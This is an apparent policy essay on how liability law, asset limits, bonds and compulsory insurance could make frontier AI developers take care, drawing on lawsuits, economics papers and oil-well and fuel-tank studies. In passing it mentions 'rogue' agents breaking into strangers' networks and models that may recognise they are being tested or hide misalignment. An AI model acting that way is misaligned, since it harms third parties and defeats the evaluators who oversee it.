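Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds when they were harmful. Much of the material concerns children, dangerous advice and data collection. The complaints also raise "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

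The states' suits bear more directly on self-certification than the families' suits do, because the states are challenging what OpenAI told the public. OpenAI pledged to put a larger share of its computing power into safety research. The states say it didn't keep that pledge, and they cite this as evidence of a façade of safety. If the states win, developers will have a reason to be careful about such promises.

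A court can compare the claim that a chatbot is "trustworthy and reliable" with the chatbot's record. A "low" rating for catastrophic risk is harder to prove false when no catastrophe has happened, especially if the developer also listed ways the rating could be wrong.

### Should a careful developer still have to pay?

American law applies strict liability to activities that are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people are careful. Someone whose blasting injures a passer-by has to pay however careful they were, just as the owner of a pet tiger has to pay if it bites someone, however good the cage was. Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI as one of these activities. In Weil's view, developers don't understand the systems they are creating, and much of the risk falls on people outside the company. Strict liability would then cover an agent that a company runs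 itself as well as one that it sells.

Whether courts would agree probably depends on whether they describe the activity as using a chatbot, which is very common, or as training frontier models, which only a few companies do. Courts have also kept this category small. It mainly covers physical harm, so it would apply more easily to a sabotaged power grid than to a leaked medical record.

According to Weil, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI directly. They argue that damages can't deal adequately with very large harms, that courts develop doctrine too slowly for this technology, and that an irrational developer might go ahead however much it stood to lose. They also point out that AI may benefit people who never pay the developer. If developers must pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit,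 they may build too little.

Weil replies to the last point that governments can subsidise those benefits directly, and already spend billions doing so. Weil would rely on compulsory insurance to deal with irrational developers. Regulators, Weil adds, have to estimate the same risks as juries, but before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury at least knows how the system failed. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciding what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

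This last reply is convincing about breach, but the portal's operator would still have to prove causation and a kind of loss the law recognises. Weil largely accepts the criticism that courts are slow and wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance. So both sides need new legislation, and they disagree mainly about what it should contain.

Anthropic supported a standard closer to negligence in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It proposed that a developer should share liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and that shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that Anthropic, in the same letter, calls AI safety a field where "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". A developer that followed best practices might therefore avoid liability even if those practices didn't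 make its model safe.

### What lawmakers have done so far

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and a year later, in September 2025, signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

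Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The limit applies to penalties for breaking the Act's own rules and doesn't cover damages that victims win in tort. In the worked example, certifying earned the developer $2 billion, so a single penalty would be at most 0.05% of that. Schwarcz and Wolff still prefer the Act's emphasis on transparency because they doubt that liability would make many AI systems safer.

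The Trump administration says it would rather use existing liability law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think this would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. In October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but didn't specify what would happen if they didn't. Legal experts cited by Eastland doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. The portal example suggests that existing law may also be too weak for private claims.

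Some members of Congress want to strengthen those claims. The CLAIM Act, a draft by Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would clarify developers' liability for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day in October (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Several senators from both parties go further and want both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

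Senate negotiators have also discussed a federal duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

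A duty of care of this kind would help with the first step of a lawsuit, but only if the bill let injured people enforce it. If only the government could enforce it, a victim would still have to rely on ordinary tort law, to the extent that the bill didn't displace it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A directive doesn't bind private companies by itself, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for that country to pass its law. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

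But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, property damage, or the destruction or corruption of personal files. The operator of a government portal could not use it, and neither could a patient whose records were only leaked, though data protection law might help the patient.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

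### How much does a developer stand to lose today?

If a claimant has a 70% chance of success at each of the four steps, and the chances are independent, the claimant wins only 24% of the time, less than the 40% that the worked example required. Winning 40% of the time would require about an 80% chance at each step. Someone physically injured by an agent after an obvious lapse might have chances that high. The operator of the Medicare portal almost certainly wouldn't, because the loss step alone could defeat the claim.

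The threat is somewhat greater than these odds suggest, because companies also pay to settle cases they might have won. With 33 coordinated suits and nine states against it, OpenAI has a strong financial reason to make ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users. It has a much weaker financial reason to prevent an agent from entering a stranger's network and doing little damage, even though such an incident may be better evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

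Legal uncertainty makes self-certification less credible, though it might make some developers more careful because they can't rule out an enormous verdict. Outsiders can infer something from a developer's willingness to face liability only if they know roughly what an unsafe developer would expect to pay. They can't estimate this under present law for harm to strangers by autonomous agents, so a developer's exposure to lawsuits gives them little reason to believe its "low" rating for catastrophic risk.

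## What if the damage is larger than the developer's assets?

A judgment-proof developer has no financial reason to avoid harm beyond what it can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this changes the behaviour of people and firms that might cause accidents.

Shavell concludes that those with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause take too little care, and also do risky things they shouldn't do at all. For example, suppose an electricity company with $100 million in assets is planning a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant only because it can't lose more than $100 million, and then spend too little on making it safe.

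A short formula captures the reasoning. Let *x* be the amount of care a firm takes, *c*(*x*) the cost of that care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident that remains, *h* the harm and *A* the firm's assets. A strictly liable firm chooses *x* to minimise

*c*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) × min(*A*, *h*)

where min(*A*, *h*) means whichever of the two is smaller. As long as *A* is larger, the firm counts the whole harm. Once *h* is larger, *h* drops out of the formula, and the firm takes the same care whether the accident would be slightly too big for it or a thousand times too big. If the harm is ten times the assets, the firm will pay for a precaution only if each dollar prevents at least ten dollars of expected harm.

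### An example with Anthropic's finances

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to the prospectus it filed in October (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). It offered about $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November, and the stock market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). If all the proceeds went to the company, it would have about $212 billion in cash.

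Suppose, using invented risk figures, that one of the company's models has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that a $3 billion programme of testing and containment would cut the chance to 1%. The programme would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, well over its cost. Suppose also that victims always win in court, unless the law holds companies liable only for carelessness and the company was careful. Whether the programme would save the company money depends on how much the company can lose.

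| Most the company can lose | Saved by the programme under strict liability | Saved by the programme under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $131 billion | $1.31 billion | $2.62 billion |
| $212 billion | $2.12 billion | $4.24 billion |
| $1 trillion or more | $10 billion | $20 billion |

Under strict liability, the programme only halves the company's chance of having to pay. Whether the company has $131 billion or $212 billion to lose, that reduction would save it less than the programme's $3 billion cost, so it would skip the programme.

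The negligence column assumes that a court would consider it careless to skip the programme. A company that ran the programme would then owe nothing even if the catastrophe happened, so it would save its whole expected payment. For a company with $212 billion to lose, that saving is enough to make it run the programme. Shavell proves more generally that a lack of assets weakens the incentive to take care, but less so under negligence than under strict liability. This counts against Weil's preference for strict liability, at least for harms far larger than a company's assets. But the advantage of negligence depends on the court knowing which precautions were reasonable, and experts in frontier AI are still working that out.

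Neither rule does much to influence whether the company releases the model. Under strict liability, with $212 billion to lose, the company would expect to pay $4.24 billion for a model whose expected harm is $20 billion. Under negligence, it would run the programme, owe nothing, and release a model whose expected harm was still $10 billion.

Anthropic's shares were worth more than $1 trillion, but that alone doesn't put it in the bottom row, because the company doesn't hold that money. To pay victims, it would have to sell new shares just after its model had caused a catastrophe, when investors would probably pay much less for them. The fall in the share price would itself be a reason for care, since the owners could lose the shares' full value and many of the people who run the company are owners, but the price would fall even if nobody could sue.

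### How much could AI companies pay?

Trout tested whether AI developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers would cover. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought it extremely unlikely that any of them would fail to pay it.

Several start-ups probably would have failed. Their annualised revenue was under $10 million at Imbue, about $30 million at Mistral, $100 million at Cohere and $2 billion at Anthropic. Most of their value lay in algorithms, reputation and staff, which creditors can't easily sell. The staff can also leave, since California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Trout thought Anthropic was the start-up most likely to survive by raising more money, if its investors weren't scared off.

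OpenAI was harder to classify. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and its own projections implied a loss of as much as $14 billion in 2026. It might have raised the $20 billion, or its backers might have rushed to sell. Because OpenAI is growing so fast, these old figures are a poor guide to what it could pay now.

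Trout also considered xAI fairly safe from insolvency, partly because Elon Musk was worth about $374 billion. But shareholders don't normally owe a company's debts. Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to rescue the company or a court set aside its separate legal identity, which courts rarely do.

Anthropic has since moved from the group of developers that might be unable to pay to the group that could. At the time of its prospectus, it had enough cash to pay a $20 billion judgment more than six times over. Trout had predicted that the start-ups would end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and that nobody could tell which.

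The cash may be gone by the time a court orders payment. A large lawsuit can take years, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had on hand. If the company went bankrupt, its suppliers would have claims too. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are generally paid first, and accident victims share what remains with the other unsecured creditors. If Anthropic had $131 billion left, and owed $300 billion to victims and another $300 billion to suppliers for broken contracts, the victims would receive $65.5 billion, or about 22 cents on the dollar.

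Trout concluded that a lack of assets is not the main reason AI developers take too little care. This surprised Trout, who had argued the opposite in earlier work. Overconfidence and racing between companies seemed to matter at least as much. Trout points out that the standard model assumes a firm cares only about the money it has today. It leaves out future profits, anything the firm would lose by going bankrupt, and goals other than money. According to Trout, Weil still considers a lack of assets the main problem.

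Much of this disagreement is about the size of the accident. For a $20 billion accident, Trout is right about the richest developers, and Anthropic's growth has strengthened the argument. Weil's concern applies to harms far larger than what a company could raise by selling everything it owns. A $1 trillion catastrophe would exceed even Alphabet's net assets, and a self-certification of low catastrophic risk is about events of that kind.

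But if Weil is right about the problem, ordinary insurance is a weak remedy. Adding $20 billion of cover to Anthropic's $131 billion would raise the sum at stake by only 15%. Even if the insurer could see every precaution and priced it perfectly, the testing programme in the example would save the company $1.51 billion instead of $1.31 billion, and the company would still skip it. For a start-up with $1 billion, the same policy would multiply the sum at stake by 21. Trout therefore expects insurers to correct the problem for smaller developers but to reduce it only slightly for large ones.

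A richer developer's certificate isn't necessarily more informative either, because a richer developer usually has more to gain from certifying. In the worked example about signalling, a developer earned $2 billion by certifying a model, and courts made it pay in half of cases. If $131 billion were collectable, the developer would break even at about a 3% chance of failure, so a certificate would rule out any higher risk. But Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. If certifying a new model were worth $10 billion to it, the break-even chance would be about 15%, and it would certify a model with a 10% chance of a ruinous failure.

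### Minimum assets, compulsory insurance and bonds

To deal with defendants who cannot pay for the damage they cause, lawmakers can set a minimum asset requirement, which lets a firm carry on an activity only if it owns at least a set amount. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this keeps out those with the least reason to be careful, but does not change the behaviour of those who already own enough.

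A minimum asset requirement also excludes some parties who should be allowed to operate. In his earlier paper, Shavell describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. For this reason, the best requirement in Shavell's model is always lower than the full harm. A $50 billion requirement for frontier AI would limit the field to a handful of very large companies, and a developer's licence would show the public only that the developer had enough assets.

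Compulsory liability insurance lets a poorer firm enter the market if its cover and its own assets together reach the required amount. The insurance has to be compulsory because firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 in assets who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium insuring against harm they could not have paid for anyway.

Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, they expect to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000, so they are more likely to ask whether the activity is worth it. They may also take more care, because a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves an uninsured person $100 but takes $500 off the insured person's premium.

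The last step works only if the insurer can observe the precaution. If it can't, insured people may take less care because the insurer covers their losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Shavell adds that paying the premium leaves them with less to lose, which reduces their incentive to take care even when an accident would bankrupt them anyway. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose. In the extreme case, where the policy covers the whole harm and the insurer observes nothing, the insured person takes no care. Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement can then be the better rule.

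Insurers can check some precautions more easily than others. In Shavell's nuclear example, an insurer might easily check whether the plant has a certain safety device, but not how well the company trains its operators. An AI developer's insurer could probably check who has access to the files that make up a model, but would have more trouble finding out whether staff investigate a strange test result or explain it away.

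Two of Shavell's qualifications make compulsory insurance look better for AI developers than for ordinary people. A poor driver may be unable to afford a premium even if driving is worth a great deal to them, but a firm can borrow against the profits it expects. Shavell also sees little need for these rules where a firm's victims are its customers, who can consider the risk before buying. The argument is therefore strongest for harm to strangers, where a developer's customers also have the least reason to demand safety. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that insurance can lead owners of underground fuel tanks to take the right amount of care when fines can't, because small firms escape the fines by going bankrupt.

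A developer can post a bond by handing over cash in advance. This works like a minimum asset requirement, except that the developer can't spend the money on computing before a court orders it to pay damages. Because the money is its own, the developer also has the same reason to be careful whether or not anyone is watching.

If a guarantor posts the bond, the guarantor decides whom to back and at what price, much as an insurer does. But it expects the developer to repay it after a loss, so its main concern is whether the developer could do so. A guarantor might offer Anthropic a cheap bond because Anthropic has plenty of cash, even if it thought Anthropic's models were quite dangerous. The price of a rich developer's bond would then be weak evidence of how safe its models are.

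Shavell also considers making someone else pay, such as a parent company or a lender. This puts more money at stake, and it makes the firm more careful if the other party can observe and control the firm's behavior. Companies that rent computing to AI developers often have more money than their customers and can switch the computers off, but it is doubtful that they could tell when to do so. Criminal penalties can deter people who risk only their company's money, though prison is expensive for society. Safety regulation requires care directly, but a firm that follows the regulations doesn't have to pay for the harm it still causes.

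### What bonds did to Texas oil drillers

Oil and gas wells can leak into groundwater unless someone plugs them at the end of their lives. An operator that goes bankrupt leaves "orphan" wells, which nobody solvent is responsible for. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond or similar security. Starting in March 2002, each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence.

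The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose when to comply. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used those dates to separate the law's effect from other changes in the industry. Operators that had already renewed could be compared with those that hadn't.

The exit rate rose from roughly 11% to 16% in the year the law took effect. Among the smallest 80% of operators, production fell by about 5% once they had to post a bond. Boomhower's online appendix shows no measurable drop at licence renewal in the three years before or the three years after, so renewal itself is unlikely to have been the cause.

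Environmental results improved by much more. Operators that left the industry abandoned 65% fewer orphan wells per lease (the unit in which operators hold drilling rights). Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by 69%. The evidence on blowouts is weaker because Boomhower couldn't reliably match them to operators and had to use statewide totals. When Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, which hadn't changed its law, the fall was 51%.

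These bonds were small. Under the rules that McFarland describes in *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, an operator with up to ten wells needs a bond of $25,000. Plugging a single well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Plugging one expensive well could therefore cost about seven times the bond.

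Insurers' choices probably explain much of the effect. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that insurers set prices according to an operator's safety record and ability to pay for damage. Many small operators cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Larger firms with better records took over most of the output. A modest bond can evidently have a large effect if the operator is small and a selective backer has to agree to support it.

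Outsiders could also learn something from an operator's failure to get a bond, but not the exact reason for it. The operator might have had a bad record or too little money, or the bond market might have been at fault. In its analysis of a 2003 bill, the Texas House Research Organization relays supporters' complaint that many small producers couldn't get a bond at a reasonable price. Some of the operators that left may have been safe, a drawback that Shavell's model predicts.

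The Texas results are least informative about large companies like those that dominate frontier AI. Among the largest fifth of operators, Boomhower finds no clear increase in exits and no meaningful change in violations. Those firms could already pay for their accidents, and an ordinary bond didn't change their incentives. A similar bond might change the behavior of a start-up that sells risky agents, but it would have little effect on Alphabet.

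A bond for a very rich developer would have to be enormous, and lawmakers would have to keep raising it. They have done this poorly with oil wells. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that 11 of 13 states required bonds too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. McFarland notes that Texas had last revised its amounts in 1991. Anthropic's finances have changed greatly in little more than a year, so a bond that seemed severe in 2025 might be trivial to it now.

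### Moving the risk to a company with less to lose

Large firms can also reduce their liability by getting smaller ones to do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. The damages can be huge, and the delay gives a company time to shift liability for them by handing the hazardous stage of production to a separate small firm, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill.

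In a book chapter on the same subject, Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how often small corporations entered risky industries. They take this as a sign that divestiture may be a significant problem. This evidence is indirect, however, because firms enter an industry for many reasons.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* reports more mixed results from comparing American states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up toxic waste with states that didn't. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of pollution releases, once the analysis accounted for the possibility that states with worse pollution were more likely to adopt it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but the number of small firms didn't necessarily grow. This suggests that liability can reduce accidents overall and still leave the most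 dangerous work with the firms least able to pay.

The most detailed evidence comes from oil and gas. The NBER summary covers work by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman on hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and low-value wells tend to pass to smaller firms. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that changed operators were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than those that stayed with the same operator. The gap was larger when the buyer was small.

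Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A small firm with low costs can run an old well profitably after a large firm would have given up, and wells that passed to small firms were more likely to keep producing. But a seller also escapes the plugging bill if the buyer can't pay it, and a buyer that expects to go bankrupt can offer a higher price. The researchers consider both motives, which are hard to separate.

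AI developers have similar opportunities. A rich developer could license its model to a thinly funded company that runs the agents, or put its riskiest experiments in a subsidiary that owns very little. It would still owe damages for its own careless design. But if a jury put most of the fault on the smaller company, in some states the victims would go without that share of the damages.

This danger doesn't depend on how rich frontier developers are today, and bonds or compulsory insurance could do more about it than about the limits of the developers' own assets. The law could attach the requirement to the model, so that whoever runs it must show adequate cover or get the developer to guarantee the debt. The developer would then have a reason to check how careful its customer is. Small companies will probably be able to afford capabilities that only the richest companies have now, and the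 rule would help then too.

### What private insurance did to Michigan's fuel tanks

Since the late 1980s, American petrol stations have had to show they can pay for leaks from their underground tanks, usually with at least $1 million of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide this cover. The funds charged each station the same price whatever its risk, so an owner with a rusting steel tank paid the same as an owner with a new fibreglass tank.

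The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois rescued its fund by raising the petrol tax. Michigan closed its fund, and station owners had to buy private insurance, with premiums that depended on their equipment. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) followed individual stations over 14 years to see what difference Michigan's switch made.

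The share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan compared with neighbouring states that kept their funds. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million in clean-up costs. Owners had a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed. Every station needed cover under either system, so the result isn't only due to safer owners choosing private insurance.

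The study compared privately insured stations with stations covered by a state fund that paid for leaks and charged careless owners nothing extra, which is close to the worst case in Shavell's theory. It does not show that private insurance made stations more careful than they would have been with no insurance. An AI developer that currently bears its own losses starts from a different position, and insurance could make it either more or less careful.

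Michigan's insurers also had a risk that was unusually easy to price. They could find out how old a tank was, what it was made of and whether it had a double wall. Federal rules required equipment to detect leaks, and an owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day. There were about 6,300 new leaks a year across the country, by a 2010 government estimate, so insurers could check their prices against many claims. Break-ins by AI agents may become frequent and visible enough for insurers to price them similarly, but no insurer has a record of AI catastrophes or a reliable test for hidden misalignment.

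## Can insurers judge an AI developer's safety better than hired auditors?

Weil thinks insurers would judge AI developers more honestly than auditors whom the developers choose and pay, even though Michigan's insurers knew far more about fuel tanks than anyone knows about hidden misalignment. Weil's essay replies to proposals for government to license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to certify developers against safety standards.

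### Weil's argument

Several IVOs would compete for developers' business, and each would depend on continued fees from the companies it certifies. A strict one would lose clients to a lenient one. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay bonds and similar securities. The companies that issued the securities could choose the agency that would give the best grade. This pressured the agencies to be lenient, and the 2008 financial crisis discredited them.

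Supporters of IVOs reply that government could revoke the licence of any IVO that graded too leniently. But to spot lenient grading, officials would have to second-guess technical judgments about frontier AI. Weil answers that if they could do that reliably, there would be much less reason to hand the job to private verifiers.

Customers could punish a verifier whose certificates are worthless, but Weil expects this to work only where the customers are the people at risk. If a rogue model attacks a stranger's network, the developer's customers may not suffer, so they have little reason to insist on a strict certificate.

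An insurer has a financial reason to judge a developer's risk accurately, because it pays claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the client if it overestimates it. Its money is at risk throughout the policy, so it also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer, and it can require the developer to fix problems to stay covered. It could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an independent firm to do the evaluation, in which case the firm would be working for a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

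Weil concludes that the law should require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers verify developers' safety. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil says neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe. However, setting the minimum would require some estimate of how much harm a model could do.

The developer would also choose and pay its insurer, so the argument works only if the insurer cares more about avoiding losses than about winning the business. Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of a loss that would use up its whole policy. An insurer that charged a quarter of the right price would still have about an 82% chance of getting through five years without such a loss. Trout relays a suggestion that underwriters may deliberately charge too little where claims take years to emerge, because they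 can make the sales now and leave the claims to their successors.

Before the 2008 crisis, AIG, an insurance group, sold contracts that worked much like insurance on mortgage-linked securities. It misjudged the risk despite having a great deal of its own money at stake, and it needed a government rescue. Weil accepts that having money at stake is necessary for good verification but not sufficient. The insurer also needs enough capital for the losses it covers, and the developer should keep part of each loss.

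### What outsiders can learn from a premium

Suppose a developer pays $40 million a year for $500 million of cover (both figures are invented). If the insurer expects at least to break even, it must think the chance of paying out the full $500 million is below about 8% a year, because at 8% the expected payout would equal the premium.

The insurer's actual estimate is probably well below that, because the premium also has to cover smaller claims, expenses, the cost of holding capital and a margin for uncertainty. According to Trout, insurers typically aim to pay out 40–60% of their premiums in claims. At 50%, the insurer would expect to pay $20 million a year in claims, so the chance of a full-limit loss could be at most 4%.

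Even the 8% ceiling does not hold if the insurer is willing to lose money at first. Trout expects that some insurers might charge too little in a new market to win customers and to collect claims data before their rivals do.

The ceiling is also on the chance of a successful claim, not the chance of harm. If courts made the developer pay in only half the cases where its model did $500 million of damage, an 8% chance of a successful claim would mean a 16% chance of the damage. A court ruling that made such cases harder to win would lower the premium without making the model any safer.

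A high premium may mostly reflect the insurer's ignorance. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy limit. Insurers told Trout that catastrophic cover for a frontier developer might cost 6–10% of the limit, if anyone offered it. Someone who saw a developer paying 8% couldn't tell whether the insurer had found something alarming or just knew little about the risk.

Weil sees an advantage in this, because the extra charge would act as "a tax on opacity and misalignment" that a developer could reduce by making its systems easier to assess. That gives developers a good reason to be more transparent, but it also means that the premium could fall without the model becoming any less dangerous.

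A premium contains the least information about catastrophes. Suppose the same developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. This adds only $500,000 to the insurer's expected annual claims, because the policy pays at most $500 million. If the chance rose to 1%, expected harm would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but the insurer's expected claims would rise by only $4.5 million. Outsiders could easily attribute the resulting premium increase to higher expenses or weaker competition among insurers.

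The premium reliably reflects risk only up to the capital at stake, so Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Public oversight would continue for the risks that the premium doesn't reflect. Without a disclosure rule, outsiders might not even learn the premium, because it is a term in a private contract. Weil notes that insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators. But American "surplus lines" insurers, which specialise in new and unusual risks, are largely exempt.

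A published assessment would be more useful than a premium, because readers could see what the insurer examined and what it couldn't. But insurers would have to be held liable for false assessments before a catastrophe, since they might be bankrupt afterwards. A court could, for example, compare the published assessment with the insurer's internal documents. This would expose an insurer that hid its doubts, but not one that sincerely believed a false assessment.

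### Does insurance make the insured more careful?

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers reduce harm. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than government can. A shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, explains why insurers would want to regulate safety. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can offer a lower premium and win customers. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer also keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss.

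Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that workplaces became safer, especially at larger firms, when insurers adjusted each employer's premium to its injury record. Injuries at a large firm are frequent enough for insurers to adjust its premium this way, but AI catastrophes would be too rare.

Insurers can also discourage lying. An insurer may accept the answers on an application without checking them all, and investigate only if the customer later makes a claim. If it finds that the customer lied about something important, it can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. An AI developer that exaggerated its safeguards could therefore lose its cover just when it needed it. This probably gives the developer a stronger reason to be honest than it has when writing a public safety report. But the people it had injured might then get no compensation, so laws on compulsory insurance often restrict this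 remedy. The threat also can't correct wrong answers that a developer sincerely believes.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical. As Trout reports, they regard a deductible as an absence of insurance, not a way for insurance to make people careful. A company that must pay the first $1 million of a loss has a reason to protect that $1 million, but without the policy it would have a reason to protect all its assets. An insurer's precautions may therefore only undo some of the carelessness that its cover encourages. Abraham and Schwarcz add that an insurer may pay to make a customer safer and then lose the customer to a rival, which can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement.

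*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) offers a framework for deciding when each side is right. Trout discloses working as a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in the answer. Trout finished the research before joining, and AIUC did not pay for it.

In the framework, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. Whether they do depends largely on the customer. Insurers seldom do much to change how individual consumers behave, because there are too many of them and each can offer too little information. But a large company can supply detailed records and pays enough in premiums to justify an inspection. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

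How well insurance works also depends on the kind of risk. Insurers struggle where claims arrive decades after the exposure, as they did with asbestos, or where the technology and the law keep changing. Studies of pollution insurance found that it sometimes increased small, frequent releases but seemed to reduce catastrophic ones such as oil spills.

Specialist insurers tend to prevent more losses than general ones, and nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders. An insurer with a monopoly also has more reason to invest in prevention, because no rival can take the customers it has made safer.

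Frontier AI is a mixed case by these criteria. The developers are few, large and able to produce plenty of records, which makes insurance more promising. But their technology changes quickly, the law is unsettled, and criminals may misuse the models.

Trout's preference for a single insurer is hard to reconcile with Weil's argument, which relies on competition to make prices accurate. Competition stops insurers from overcharging, but it also lets a developer leave an insurer that asks too many questions. A monopoly would prevent this, but outsiders would have no second insurer's estimate to compare with the first. Trout also warns that a monopoly could discourage better safety standards under a negligence rule. Since courts rarely fault a company for taking its industry's normal precautions, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer the normal standard to stay low. This is one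 reason Trout favors strict liability.

### Electrical goods, cars and nuclear plants

Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, certifies the safety of electrical goods and many other products. According to Weil, it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electricity because they had to pay when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a lamp are usually the ones it could hurt.

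UL's early history supports the claim that insurers will pay for serious testing when their own money is at risk. Its later history suggests that a tester can stay honest even when the manufacturer pays, if customers care about the result. But UL had an easier task than an AI evaluator, because an AI model, unlike a lamp, may recognise that it is being tested.

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in crashes and avoid hitting pedestrians. The institute publishes its ratings, so outsiders can learn from them, which they can't do with a confidential premium. Insurers can also compare the ratings with a huge number of claims. Trout and colleagues say the institute's ratings and its lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads and medical care also contributed, so it's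 unclear how much of the fall was due to insurers.

AI insurers could jointly fund a similar institute. This would ease the problem that Abraham and Schwarcz describe, because no insurer would have to pay alone for research that also helped its rivals.

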